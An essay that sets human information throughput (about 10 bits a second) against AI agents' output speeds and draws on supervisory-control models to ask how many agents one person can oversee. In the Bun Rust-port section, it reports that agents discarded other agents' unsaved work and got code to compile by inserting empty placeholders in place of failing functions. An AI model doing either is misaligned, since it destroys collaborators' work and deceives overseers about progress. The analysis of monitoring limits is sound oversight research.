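Reading and typing speeds are measured in words a minute, and choices among Hick's lamps in milliseconds. Converting them all to bits a second makes them comparable. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) does this for a dozen activities and concludes that people perceive, choose and act at about 10 bits a second, whatever they are doing. Zheng and Meister, both neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, ran no new experiments. Zheng recalls in Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that she doubted the result at first and checked it against about a century of published work.

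The parlour game Twenty Questions roughly illustrates how human information throughput can be estimated. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the remaining possibilities, so 20 questions can single out one thing among about a million. If the guesser usually wins, the other player was probably choosing from no more than a million things, or at most 20 bits of information. Thinking of something takes a few seconds, so the rate is 10 bits a second or less.

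### A fast typist's 10 bits

Zheng and Meister's main example is a typist copying a handwritten manuscript at 120 words a minute. At 5 characters a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. Each character of English carries about 1 bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. In *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, The Transmitter's interview with both researchers, Meister explains the result another way. In the next second the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters, and picking one of 1,024 equally likely strings takes 10 bits.

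Few people type that fast. The volunteers in Dhakal and colleagues' test averaged 52 words a minute, or about 4.3 bits a second by the same calculation.

One bit per character looks too low at first. English needs 26 letters and a space, and if all 27 symbols were equally likely, each would carry 4.75 bits. But readers can often guess the next character. After "the supplier sent an invoi", almost everyone expects a "c", so the "c" tells them almost nothing. The average information per character is the entropy:

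H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible next character, and the sum runs over all of them. If a reader can name the most likely next character with 90 percent confidence, and the other 26 symbols share the remaining 10 percent equally, the entropy is 0.94 bits. In real text the entropy varies from character to character, because the first letter of a word is usually harder to guess than the last. The average of about 1 bit comes from a 1951 study by Claude Shannon.

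Random strings lack the patterns that make English predictable. If every character carried 4.75 bits and the typist could not exceed 10 bits a second, her speed would fall from 10 keystrokes a second to about 2, or 25 words a minute. Zheng and Meister report that expert typists slow down sharply on random characters, though they give no figure. The slowdown is consistent with a limit on information rate, but practice could also explain some of it, since experts have typed "the" many thousands of times and "xqj" hardly ever.

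### Which differences count

The amount of information in someone's behaviour depends on how finely an observer measures it. An observer who records a scratch of the toe in microns rather than centimetres can distinguish far more movements, and so counts more bits. Zheng and Meister avoid this problem by considering only behaviour that serves a definite task. For a typist copying text, they count which keys are pressed but ignore millisecond differences in timing, which don't affect the copied text.

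They write the information as I = H(A) − H(A|C). H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions, and H(A|C) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows the full context, including the task. For a flawless copy typist the second term is zero, because the manuscript determines every key. Mistakes make it larger. Suppose the office manager is checking a test batch in which half of the payments are fraudulent. If she always answers correctly, she conveys 1 bit per payment. If she is wrong 10 percent of the time, she conveys only 0.53 bits, because the other 0.47 bits is noise.

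### From memory contests to Tetris

Zheng and Meister's other entries come from laboratory studies, memory contests and competitive games.

| Activity | Bits a second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | Record holder recalled 1,467 digits after 5 minutes of study |
| Pressing the key for a lit lamp | about 5 | Choice experiments by Hick, Hyman and others |
| Tetris, top-ranked players | about 7 | 36 possible placements, 3 to 4 pieces a second |
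| Typing English | 10 | 120 words a minute, 1 bit a character |
| StarCraft, professional players | 10 | Up to 1,000 actions a minute |
| Moving an arm between small targets | 10–12 | Bursts of up to 20 seconds by practised people |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
| Listening to English | about 13 | 160 words a minute, 1 bit a character |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
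| Reading English | 28–45 | 7 to 9 letters per glance of 200 to 250 milliseconds |
| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 | About two objects named after a half-second view |
| Speaking, 17 languages | 39 | Speed of speech multiplied by its information density |

The entry for lamps agrees with the slope of Hick's law, since 200 milliseconds per bit is 5 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister use blindfolded cube solving and card memorisation to test whether slow fingers or a weak memory explain the low estimates. Tommy Cherry, an American competitor, looked at a scrambled cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it in about 7 more. Specifying one of the cube's possible arrangements takes 65 bits, so he took in the cube at 11.8 bits a second with little need for fast movement. If his hands had been the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister argue, he should have spent much less time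 looking than turning. Having to remember the cube for several seconds might also have slowed him, but the record holder for memorising a deck of cards had a higher rate, 17.7 bits a second, even though contestants don't start to recall the deck until five minutes after they first see it.

Zheng and Meister call the results remarkably concordant, although the highest is ten times the lowest. They consider their estimates reliable to within a factor of two either way, which is precise enough for their purpose of comparing behaviour with the senses. They estimate that the 6 million colour-sensing cells in one eye can each transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion altogether. This is more than 100 million times the rate of the typist's choices, so a tenfold range makes little difference to the comparison. The range matters more to an employer planning a workload, who might need one employee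 or ten for the same work.

Some entries in the table are also less precise than they look. The reading figure of 28 to 45 bits a second is based on eye movements. Brysbaert's measured average of 238 words a minute is about 22 characters a second, including spaces, which gives 22 bits a second at 1 bit per character. For StarCraft, a strategy video game, the table lists 10 bits a second, but the paper's appendix gives 16.7, based on a generous 1 bit for each of 1,000 actions a minute.

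Zheng and Meister's figure of about 7 bits a second for Tetris appears to be a mistake. A choice among 36 equally likely placements carries 5.2 bits, so three or four pieces a second would give 16 to 21 bits a second. Multiplying 36 by 3.5 and then taking the logarithm gives about 7, but the logarithm should come first. The corrected number is an upper bound, because good players would never consider most of the placements.

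The figure for recognising objects comes from a study by George Sziklai. Fifty people saw 16 line drawings for half a second. All of them recognised at least one, most recognised two, and one person named three. Sziklai assumed that people were choosing from about 1,000 common nouns, which makes each object worth 10 bits, so two objects in half a second make 40 bits a second. But people may have continued identifying the objects after the drawings disappeared, in which case they took longer than half a second and the true rate is lower.

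Many of the other entries describe champions at their peak. Zheng and Meister note that people rarely work at capacity in ordinary life and need 10 bits per second only in the worst moments.

### Why speech is both 39 and 13 bits a second

The table lists 39 bits a second for speaking and about 13 for listening, although a speaker and a listener handle the same words at the same speed. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (Moore, 2025), a paper on human speech and animal calls, cites a similar pair of numbers. Coupé and colleagues found that speakers of all the languages they examined transmit about 39 bits a second at the phonetic level (speech sounds), while Bergey and DeDeo estimated about 13 bits a second at the level of words.

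Both figures can be right, because the information in an utterance depends on how much of it the receiver can already predict. At 150 words a minute, 39 bits a second is 15.6 bits a word, enough to pick one word from about 50,000 equally likely ones, and 13 bits a second is 5.2 bits a word, enough to pick one from about 37. Someone who hears "please pay this month's" expects far fewer than 50,000 possible next words. The higher figure is closer to the information needed to send the words to someone who ignores the context, and the lower one is closer to what is new to someone following the conversation. The teams used more elaborate methods than this, but the method behind the higher figure likewise treated less of the language as predictable. Zheng and Meister mention that the team that reported 39 bits a second acknowledged that the true rate is lower, because its method leaves in much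 of the redundancy of language.

Coupé's team also found a trade-off between speech rate and information density. Fast speech tends to use more common words, which carry less information, and speakers slow down for words the listener wouldn't expect. This keeps the average information rate fairly steady. Moore doubts that the rate is constant from moment to moment, because it changes with the situation and the speakers' effort.

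Zheng and Meister calculate 13 bits a second for listening from a recommended narration speed of 160 words a minute, using the same 1 bit per character as for typing. Bergey and DeDeo reach the same number by a different calculation. If the speaking entry were also 13, talking, listening and fast typing would all fall between 10 and 13 bits a second, which would support a common limit more strongly than the printed table does. Reading would still be well above that range.

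### Whether control of the body counts

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including them would produce a vastly higher rate, but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. In 2025 he and Pruszynski published *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* in *Nature Neuroscience*. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate in fibroblasts* (Cook, 2026) cites that article as an example of resistance to the estimate.

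*The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, by Angle of Paradromics, estimates the data rate needed to describe a person's posture. It divides the body into 14 joint groups, allows each one 10 positions and records them 10 times a second. Specifying one of 10 positions takes 3.32 bits, so the total is 14 × 3.32 × 10, or about 465 bits a second. Paradromics develops brain implants and has a commercial interest in high data rates.

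This calculation makes the error Zheng and Meister warn against when they say not to count the keys on a keyboard. It treats every combination of positions as equally likely at every moment, but someone's elbow is nearly always close to where it was a tenth of a second ago. Angle concedes that the body rules out many combinations. The real figure for posture could still be well above 10 bits a second, but his calculation doesn't show that it is. A second company post, Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, states that a pianist who reads music, listens and works the pedals must far exceed 10 bits a second, but it doesn't calculate a rate.

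Angle's better argument concerns experience. He imagines a carnival game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a picture shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. By Zheng and Meister's method, each throw is worth 1 bit. But the player also has to find the animal in the picture, aim, and correct the movement of the arm, which are all part of what playing feels like. Someone who told a robot "left" or "right" would convey the same bit without the fun of playing. Angle largely accepts the low figure for carrying out tasks but denies that it describes what a person perceives or enjoys.

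Zheng and Meister reply to a different objection about unconscious processing, which is that the brain must store a great deal of visual detail that never becomes conscious. They cite experiments in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens saw only angles within about 20 degrees of vertical, a range of 40 degrees instead of 180. Even if a kitten's brain learned this new range perfectly, it gained log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The example suggests that some unconscious learning needs very little information, but it has no bearing on how many signals it takes to stay upright.

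Zheng and Meister also argue that people overestimate what they take in at a glance. Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and the rest of a scene feels detailed because people can look at any part of it at will. The one contrary report Zheng and Meister discuss describes one person who seemed to memorise patterns of 10,000 random dots in two minutes each, a rate of nearly 100 bits a second. They found no later study that supported it.

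Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, accommodates most of the disagreement by interpreting the 10 bits per second as the speed at which people update their high-level goals. A skilled cube solver might decide a few times a second which face to turn or whether to change strategy. Practised movements, reflexes and touch take care of the grip and timing, and the cube's mechanism keeps the face in line. These processes involve far more detail than the decision, but the method doesn't count them separately because they serve the same decision. On this reading, Sauerbrei's position on the body is compatible with Zheng and Meister's position on choices.

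It is less clear whether 10 bits a second is a ceiling on thought. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, quoted in Scientific American, believes that conscious thought has a natural speed limit that engineers may never overcome. Jiang is more cautious, because all the estimates come from people acting through their own hands, eyes and voices, and faster inner planning could exist that no one has measured. Zheng and Meister expect a brain implant to run at about 10 bits a second too, which implant trials can test.

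The argument about posture matters very little for the office manager, because approving payments is conscious work, and Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for such work.

### Using the figure for a person who checks an agent

In the payment example, the manager makes one approval a minute. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, so her rate is at most 0.017 bits a second. At 10 bits a second, she would make 600 approvals a minute. She spends the 60 seconds finding out which answer is correct, and her rate in bits doesn't include that work.

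Estimates of human throughput in bits per second require a known set of alternatives with known probabilities. Picking out one lamp among ten meets this requirement, as does recalling the order of a deck of cards. The estimates leave out work such as checking an invoice, because nobody can list everything that might be wrong with it or put a probability on each item. *Information Theory and Cognition*, a review of attempts to connect the two fields, notes that information theory deals with whole sets of possible messages, while research on thinking usually deals with one particular message. Shannon and the psychologist Lee Cronbach both warned against applying information theory too freely outside engineering.

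A rate in bits also does not measure understanding. The person who memorised 1,467 binary digits took in 4.9 bits a second, but the digits had no meaning. An accountant who spends an hour working out that a contract exposes her company to a lawsuit, and then refuses to sign it, conveys one bit, a far lower rate, even though her work may have saved the company.

Converting the 10 bits a second into tokens, to compare a person with a language model, is also misleading. At four characters a token and 1 bit a character, 10 bits a second becomes 2.5 tokens a second, but this only turns the typist's speed back into text. People read at about 5.3 tokens a second, so the supposedly universal figure would understate reading speed by about half. If each token were instead treated as a free choice from a vocabulary of, say, 100,000, it would carry 16.6 bits, and the person would seem to manage only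 0.6 tokens a second.

By these conversions, a model that writes 100 tokens a second is either 40 or about 165 times faster than a person. It writes 19 times faster than a person reads. The model's rate in bits is just as uncertain. If an agent writes "invoice matched to order" 300 times in its log, the later lines add many tokens but hardly any information for someone who has seen the pattern.

The figure does support a narrower conclusion, that a manager watching three agents has to attend to them in turn. In The Transmitter's interview, Meister describes a driver who glances from the rear-view mirror to the side mirror to the speedometer and takes in a different 10 bits each time. People can switch attention very quickly, but the rates for each source don't add together.

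## How fast AI systems write and act

A manager with three AI agents can attend to only one at a time, but all three can write at once. How far she falls behind depends on how fast each agent writes, how many are running and how many hours a day they run. These factors multiply, so a modest lead in each can produce a very large overall lead.

### The speed of one stream

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex generated a median of 33.9 tokens a second and Anthropic's Claude Code a median of 46.8. These speeds come from logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the two coding agents for real work between September 2025 and June 2026. Long and colleagues present the two medians as a range, stating that coding agents generate 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second.

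They define a step as one call to the model plus any tools it then uses. For each step, they divided the number of tokens generated by the time from the last input to the last output, so the speeds include the wait for the first token. For Codex, they could estimate the wait and the writing speed separately. The model took about 3.1 seconds to start and then wrote at a median of 61.3 tokens a second. Speeds varied widely from step to step, and Codex tended to slow down in long sessions. It generated about 43 tokens a second when the model had little text to process and about 29 when it had 185,000 tokens.

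Most of the logged work used models that have since been replaced, but the newer ones are only somewhat faster. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measured 54 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5 and roughly 2.5 times the standard speed in the model's fast mode. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports 78.1 for the larger of DeepSeek's two current models.

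| Model or agent | Tokens a second | Multiple of a reader at 5.3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, median step in logged work | 33.9 | 6 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Claude Code, median step in logged work | 46.8 | 9 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 10 | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest reasoning setting | 54 | 10 | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1 | 15 | *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* |
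| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 132 | 25 | Calculated from the standard speed |

The wait before an answer starts depends heavily on how much the model reasons first. GPT-6 Astra at its low setting takes 2.46 seconds to produce the first token of its answer, while Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest setting takes 31.3 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis. Older usability research, which Tan and colleagues review, suggests people's attention drifts after about 10 seconds.

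### What an agent does in a minute

In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, an average request from a developer led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes, which is about two and a half tool calls a minute. Most of the tool calls run a command, read a file or edit one. A reviewer who took 60 seconds to check each tool call could keep up with two in five from a single agent, or two in fifteen from three agents working at once. Few of the calls would need a full minute, since many only read files, but the reviewer would have to know which ones did.

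Individual calls can also be too quick to interrupt. In Claude Code, 70 percent of tool calls finished in under a second. If one of them deleted a folder, a person watching the screen would probably see the command only after it had run.

At least nine in ten of the Codex tool calls that Zhu and colleagues analyzed almost certainly ran without a person approving them at that moment, although the developers may have given permission in advance. For each of 253,391 calls, Zhu and colleagues subtracted the time the tool was running from the total time, leaving a difference that includes any wait for permission. The median difference was 0.13 seconds, and for nine calls in ten it was no more than 0.24 seconds. By Hick's equation, a person needs 0.32 seconds just to choose between two buttons. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals, human or automatic, explain some of the slowest calls, where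 the difference reached 10 seconds or more.

In the logs, the agent produced an average of about 4,800 output tokens per request, or 3,600 words. At 238 words a minute, a person would need 15 minutes to read what the agent produced in 4.3 minutes. Long and colleagues cite a similar figure from Anthropic, which found that one user request leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. A few very long requests raise these averages. Half of the requests in the logs finished within 38 seconds.

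Measured this way, the agent is only about 3.5 times faster than the reader, because it spends much of the 4.3 minutes waiting for its tools. The figures of 6 and 9 times faster apply only while the model is writing.

### Parallel agents and long hours

Three agents writing at once produce 19 to 26 times as much text as one person can read in the same time, or closer to 11 times as much when pauses for tool use are included. Three is a realistic number for people who use several agents, since 8 of the 14 developers Long and colleagues interviewed said they usually ran three sessions.

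Agents can also work through the night, while a person who works 40 hours a week is available less than a quarter of the time. If three agents had enough work to run all week at the average pace in the logs, they would produce about 45 times as much as one full-time employee could read. And if an agent makes a mistake at 2 a.m. and the manager logs in at 9, she can't notice it for seven hours, however fast she reads.

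The number of parallel streams can grow much more than the speed or running hours of each stream. Anthropic stated in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its main internal platform. If they all worked at the average pace in the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, about 106,000 people would have to read nonstop to keep up. The real figure could be much lower, because the count of running agents doesn't show how many were writing rather than waiting. It also doesn't show how many people were responsible for them.

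### A million new lines in 11 days

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes a project in which one engineer supervised up to 64 agents. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. It was written in the programming language Zig, and he wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that had been crashing it. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025 and employs him. He is therefore reporting on his employer's product, and no independent check of his figures was published with the account.

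The Zig code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. At 20 to 40 lines a minute, the rough rate that Long and colleagues give for reading code, a person would take 223 to 446 hours to read it once. The port took 11 days, or 264 hours including nights, so a person reading nonstop would have needed to read about 34 lines a minute to finish in that time.

But Sumner already knew the old code, and it was the new code that needed checking. The change he merged added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at the same rate would take 421 to 841 hours, more than the 264 hours in the 11 days. Working eight hours a day, he would have had to read 191 lines a minute, and Crosley regards anything above 100 as scrolling. By July the Rust code came to about 780,000 lines, which would still take 325 to 650 hours to read.

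The agents generated 690 million output tokens before the merge, an average of 726 a second. Reading them as fast as they were generated would take 137 people reading around the clock, or about 410 reading eight hours a day. Most of this gap comes from the number of agents. If all 64 had run the whole time, each would have averaged only about 11 tokens a second, roughly twice a person's reading speed.

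At the peak, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, or about 20 each. At 20 to 40 lines a minute, one person could have kept up with one average agent but not with all of them. Some of the agents were reviewing at the time, so those writing must have been faster than average. In the busiest hour the agents saved 695 sets of changes, about one every five seconds. They saved 306 between 2 and 3 a.m. on 6 May.

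### How Sumner checked the code

Sumner and Claude spent about three hours discussing how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. Sumner tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others reviewed it for mistakes, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and they had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

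He relied most on Bun's existing tests, which are written in TypeScript and so could run against both the old program and the new one. On one version of Linux, they made about 1.39 million checks. He merged the code once every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming that the tests were running and that nobody had deleted or skipped any.

He also read a lot of the code himself, comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. For most of the 11 days he watched the agents' output for problems and fixed them by changing the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. About two minutes into the first full run, for example, agents began using commands that set aside or discarded one another's unsaved work, and he had to forbid those commands. Later, some agents got the code to compile by putting empty placeholders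 in place of functions that caused errors. He added a rule for the reviewers, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 things the port had broken, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line both updated a list and checked the result. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but Rust removes it from the version that users receive, so the list stopped updating for users but still worked in the version developers use for testing. Someone comparing the two lines could easily have approved the new one, however much time they had.

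Nineteen faults is few for a million lines, but these were only the ones people had found, and Bun had not yet made its first regular release in Rust. The project was also unusually easy to check, because the old program defined the right answer and the tests already existed. An agent that writes new software, or decides whether to pay a supplier, usually has no earlier version to match. The case shows that one person can direct far more work than they can read if something else can check it, but it is weaker evidence about work that only a person can judge.

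### Output nobody reads and time spent waiting

Much of what agents write is not meant for a reader. Reasoning made up 41 percent of Codex's output tokens in the logs, which stored it in encrypted form, so the developers could not have read it there. Subtracting it lowers the median speed from 33.9 to about 20 tokens a second, a little under four times reading speed. The rest includes instructions to tools, which people also often skip. A reader who needs only the final answer might have no trouble keeping up, but someone checking how the agent reached it would miss a large part of the record.

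Agents also spend a lot of time waiting for tools. Calls that lasted more than a minute made up only 4 percent of tool calls but 85 percent of tool time. A faster model would not shorten those calls. If tools take up 60 percent of a request's time, even a model that wrote instantly would shorten the request by only 40 percent.

Over a whole session, an agent spends most of its time waiting for the person, so much of its speed goes unused. Zhu and colleagues attribute 92 percent of session time to people, about 3 percent to the model and 5 percent to tools. They call the human share "human thinking", but it includes sessions left open for hours or days. With each pause capped at one hour, the human share was still 64 percent. The median pause before a developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, while the model's median turn took 5.7 seconds.

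At other times the person waits. One request in ten in the logs took more than 6.4 minutes, and one in a hundred took about 44. On the test tasks that Artificial Analysis uses, Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting takes 23.5 to 25.4 minutes per task, depending on the provider. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed said they started more agents mainly because of this kind of idle time. One developer, who ran five or six agents at a time, said he was almost always answering questions or redirecting an agent.

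## Models of one person supervising many machines

A developer who runs five or six coding agents and spends the day answering their questions is doing what engineers call supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and intervenes occasionally while a machine runs the fast inner process. Engineers have studied this kind of work since the 1960s, working out the principles with robot arms and later applying them to drones. They have a formula for how many machines one person can run at once, though people in experiments tend to manage fewer than it predicts.

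### Moving, waiting and moving again

Space flight raised the problem of operating machines on the moon from earth. According to Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, a signal sent through relay satellites takes five to six seconds to get there and back, so an operator moving a robot arm has to wait that long to see the result. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put an artificial delay between operators and a simple remote hand. Without prompting, most of them made a movement, waited for the picture to catch up, and then moved again.

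Black, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), repeated the test with a more capable robot arm. He delayed the video picture by 3.5 seconds by running one tape through two recorders placed 26 inches apart. Three students practised for four and a half hours each, then stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg. They completed 360 trials in all, half of them with the delay. Without being told how to cope with the delay, all three moved the arm and then waited for the picture to catch up. Task time rose linearly with the number of waits, and precise placement needed the most waits. Ten waits add 35 seconds to a task, however fast the operator moves.

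Operators can therefore save time by giving larger instructions, so that they wait less often. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967) considers how to carry out complicated tasks on the moon by command from earth. Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who supervised Black's thesis, describes the solution in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*. The operator sends goals, constraints and plans for things that might go wrong. A computer at the far end carries out the movements using its own sensors, then reports what it has done and where it had difficulty. If "pick up the block" is one instruction instead of ten movements, the operator waits once. Giving an AI agent a whole task instead of one step at a time reduces waiting in the same way.

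Sheridan adds that supervisory control helps even without a signal delay, because a machine sometimes has to react faster than a remote operator can, for instance to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object.

He also describes a display that draws the arm's predicted position over the delayed video, so the operator can move with more confidence and stop less often. This works because engineers can calculate where an arm will go. Predicting what an AI agent will do with someone's inbox is much harder.

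### Five roles at different speeds

In later work Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five roles: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. In the payment example, the office manager plans when she decides which invoices to pay this month and the largest payment the agent may make by itself. She instructs the agent by typing the request, monitors it by checking its progress, and intervenes when she stops a duplicate payment. She learns from the result when she adds a rule about duplicates to next month's instruction.

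A supervisor can plan, instruct and learn in her own time, before or after the agent runs. Only monitoring and intervening have to keep pace with the agent, so the gap in speed affects those two roles most. For agents too fast to supervise live, Baum and Laux suggest setting limits in advance, which moves work from those roles into planning. Long and colleagues also draw on supervisory control, and they add the task of dividing work among agents, which a supervisor of one agent doesn't have. Developers with several coding agents must make sure that no two edit the same file and that none starts before another agent it depends on has finished.

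### A fast loop inside a slow one

Supervisory control depends on a separation of time scales. In a car with cruise control, a computer adjusts the engine many times a second to hold a set speed, and the driver changes the setting every few minutes. The driver can be slower than the computer as long as the car stays close to the set speed between adjustments. If the speed could drift by 50 miles an hour between glances at the dashboard, the driver would have to watch it constantly, and cruise control would save little effort.

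The machine's fast inner loop therefore has to stay within known bounds between the person's checks. Suppose an agent makes six payments a minute, may spend up to $500 on each, and is checked by its manager once an hour. The most it can lose between checks is 360 times $500, or $180,000. If a new model doubles its pace, the possible loss doubles to $360,000 under the same rules. The manager could check every half hour to bring the figure back down. She could also limit the agent to $10,000 an hour in total. Unlike a limit on single actions, a limit on the hourly total does not weaken as the agent speeds up.

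Spending is easy to cap, but harm from other mistakes is harder to add up. An agent can leak a confidential file with one misaddressed email. Cruise control also has a speedometer to measure the one thing it must hold steady, while an agent's software usually has no comparable measure of whether the agent is still doing what its user meant.

### Two conditions for keeping up

A person can supervise a machine live only if two conditions hold. Under the deadline condition, response time must be shorter than the time to harm. Response time includes every human step in the loop and any time the request waits while the person deals with something else. Under the workload condition, the arrival rate of requests multiplied by the handling time must stay below one. If each request takes 3 minutes, 10 requests an hour take up 0.5 of the person's time and 18 take up 0.9. Twenty take up all of it, and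 above that rate the backlog keeps growing.

A person who meets the workload condition can still miss deadlines, because requests arrive at uneven intervals. Two may come within a minute, then none for 15 minutes. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can be used to estimate the resulting delays. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes applying it to one operator who deploys unmanned aircraft, boats and submarines in a simulation.

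In the simplest model, requests arrive at random, handling times vary around an average, and one person deals with the requests in order. The average time from a request's arrival to its completion is then:

average time = handling time / (1 − share of the person's time taken up)

If each request takes 3 minutes to handle, the average time to complete one, including the wait, is 3 / 0.5 = 6 minutes at 10 requests an hour and 3 / 0.1 = 30 minutes at 18 an hour. The same model gives the share of requests that miss a deadline. The last column of the table assumes that harm occurs 10 minutes after a request arrives.

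| Requests an hour | Share of the person's time | Average minutes per request, including waiting | Share that take more than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 3.3 | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 6 | 19% |
| 15 | 75% | 12 | 43% |
| 18 | 90% | 30 | 72% |
| 19 | 95% | 60 | 85% |

Going from 18 to 19 requests an hour adds only 3 minutes of work but doubles the average time between a request's arrival and its completion. To finish 95 percent of requests within 10 minutes, the person can accept only about two an hour, and is idle for about 54 minutes of each hour. Few employers would leave someone idle that long, but if they fill the time with other work, urgent requests have to wait behind it.

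The model assumes that handling times vary a lot, with many short requests and a few very long ones. If every request took exactly 3 minutes, the averages would be 4.5 minutes instead of 6 and 16.5 instead of 30. A second person working from the same queue would cut the 30 minutes to 3.8, because both would rarely be busy when a request comes in. Adding more people could remove the rest of the waiting, but handling a request would still take 3 minutes on average.

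### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can keep running at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a machine can run acceptably without human attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person must attend to a machine before leaving it alone again.

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

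If an agent runs for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, it takes up 3 minutes of every 15, or a fifth of the person's attention, so one person can run five of them. In the logs of real agents that Zhu and colleagues collected, the average request ran for 4.3 minutes. If a developer took 2 minutes to read each result and write the next request, the same calculation would give about three agents, which is also the number many developers run. The 2 minutes is a guess, though, and developers may have other reasons to stop at three.

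Suppose a new agent works twice as fast but needs the same help per unit of work. It needs help after 6 minutes instead of 12, so the fan-out falls from five to (6 + 3) / 3, or three. Total output stays at 4 hours of the old agent's work per hour, because the person can still make only 20 three-minute visits an hour, and each visit leads to as much work as the old agent did in 12 minutes. Even an agent that worked instantly would produce no more, because the person couldn't make any more visits.

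Total work increases if each visit to a robot starts more work or takes less time. Either doubling the neglect time to 24 minutes or halving the interaction time to 1.5 minutes raises the fan-out from five to nine and doubles the work. Olsen and Goodrich warn that the two quantities affect each other. A robot that accepted instructions in formal logic might run for a long time without help, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator gained nothing. They also note that slowing a robot down raises its fan-out by lengthening its neglect time, but does not finish a search any sooner. Fan-out alone is therefore a poor target for a company that wants more work done.

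The formula also assumes that someone knows when a machine has stopped running acceptably. Olsen and Goodrich define neglect time as the time until the machine's effectiveness falls below a chosen minimum, so a stricter minimum gives a shorter neglect time. Their example is a robot that travels in a straight line until it hits a tree. They point out that current progress can be misleading, because a robot may be approaching its target quickly while heading into a dead end. Similarly, an agent that builds on a misread instruction can appear to be making progress, and there may be no obstacle to stop it.

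### What happened when people ran many robots

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. The user dragged a marker to where each robot should go. Simple robots stopped at the first obstacle, a second type bounced off obstacles, and the most capable type planned a route around the obstacles it could sense. To measure fan-out, Olsen and Wood gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were moving on average. They replaced neglect time with activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops or gets a new command, and divided it by interaction time. For the agents that run for 12 minutes and stop for 3, this gives a fan-out of four instead of five, because it doesn't count the agent that has stopped for help.

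Eight people competing for cash prizes in a series of races kept an average of 1.5 simple robots, 2.9 bouncing robots or 5.1 planners moving. Dividing activity time by fan-out gave about the same interaction time for all three types (3.1, 2.8 and 2.9), as the formula predicts for robots with identical controls. In mazes with fewer obstacles, people kept 9.1 planners moving. On a smaller screen that forced them to scroll, the figure fell to 4.0.

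Earlier volunteers, who received a fixed payment, had produced lower numbers. Some did not try hard, and Olsen and Wood saw on the videotapes that they could easily have done better. Supervising several robots was clearly more demanding than supervising one. An employee who supervises several robots all day may well perform more like the volunteers than people competing for a prize.

In another contest Olsen and Wood changed only the robots' speed. The table gives their results for the bouncing robots. The last column multiplies speed by the number of moving robots, as a rough measure of total ground covered.

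| Robot speed | Robots moving on average | Activity time | Speed × robots moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.44 | 13.54 | 13.3 |
| 6 | 3.11 | 9.60 | 18.7 |
| 9 | 1.97 | 5.76 | 17.7 |
| 12 | 1.82 | 4.42 | 21.8 |
| 15 | 1.62 | 4.04 | 24.3 |

Robots that were five times as fast together covered only 1.8 times as much ground, because people could keep fewer of them going. This is still better than in the invoice calculation, where extra speed gained nothing. Part of the reason is that interaction time fell from 3.5 to 2.5 as the number of moving robots dropped. Olsen and Wood attribute the shorter interaction time to less monitoring and less switching between robots.

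### Why the predictions are too high

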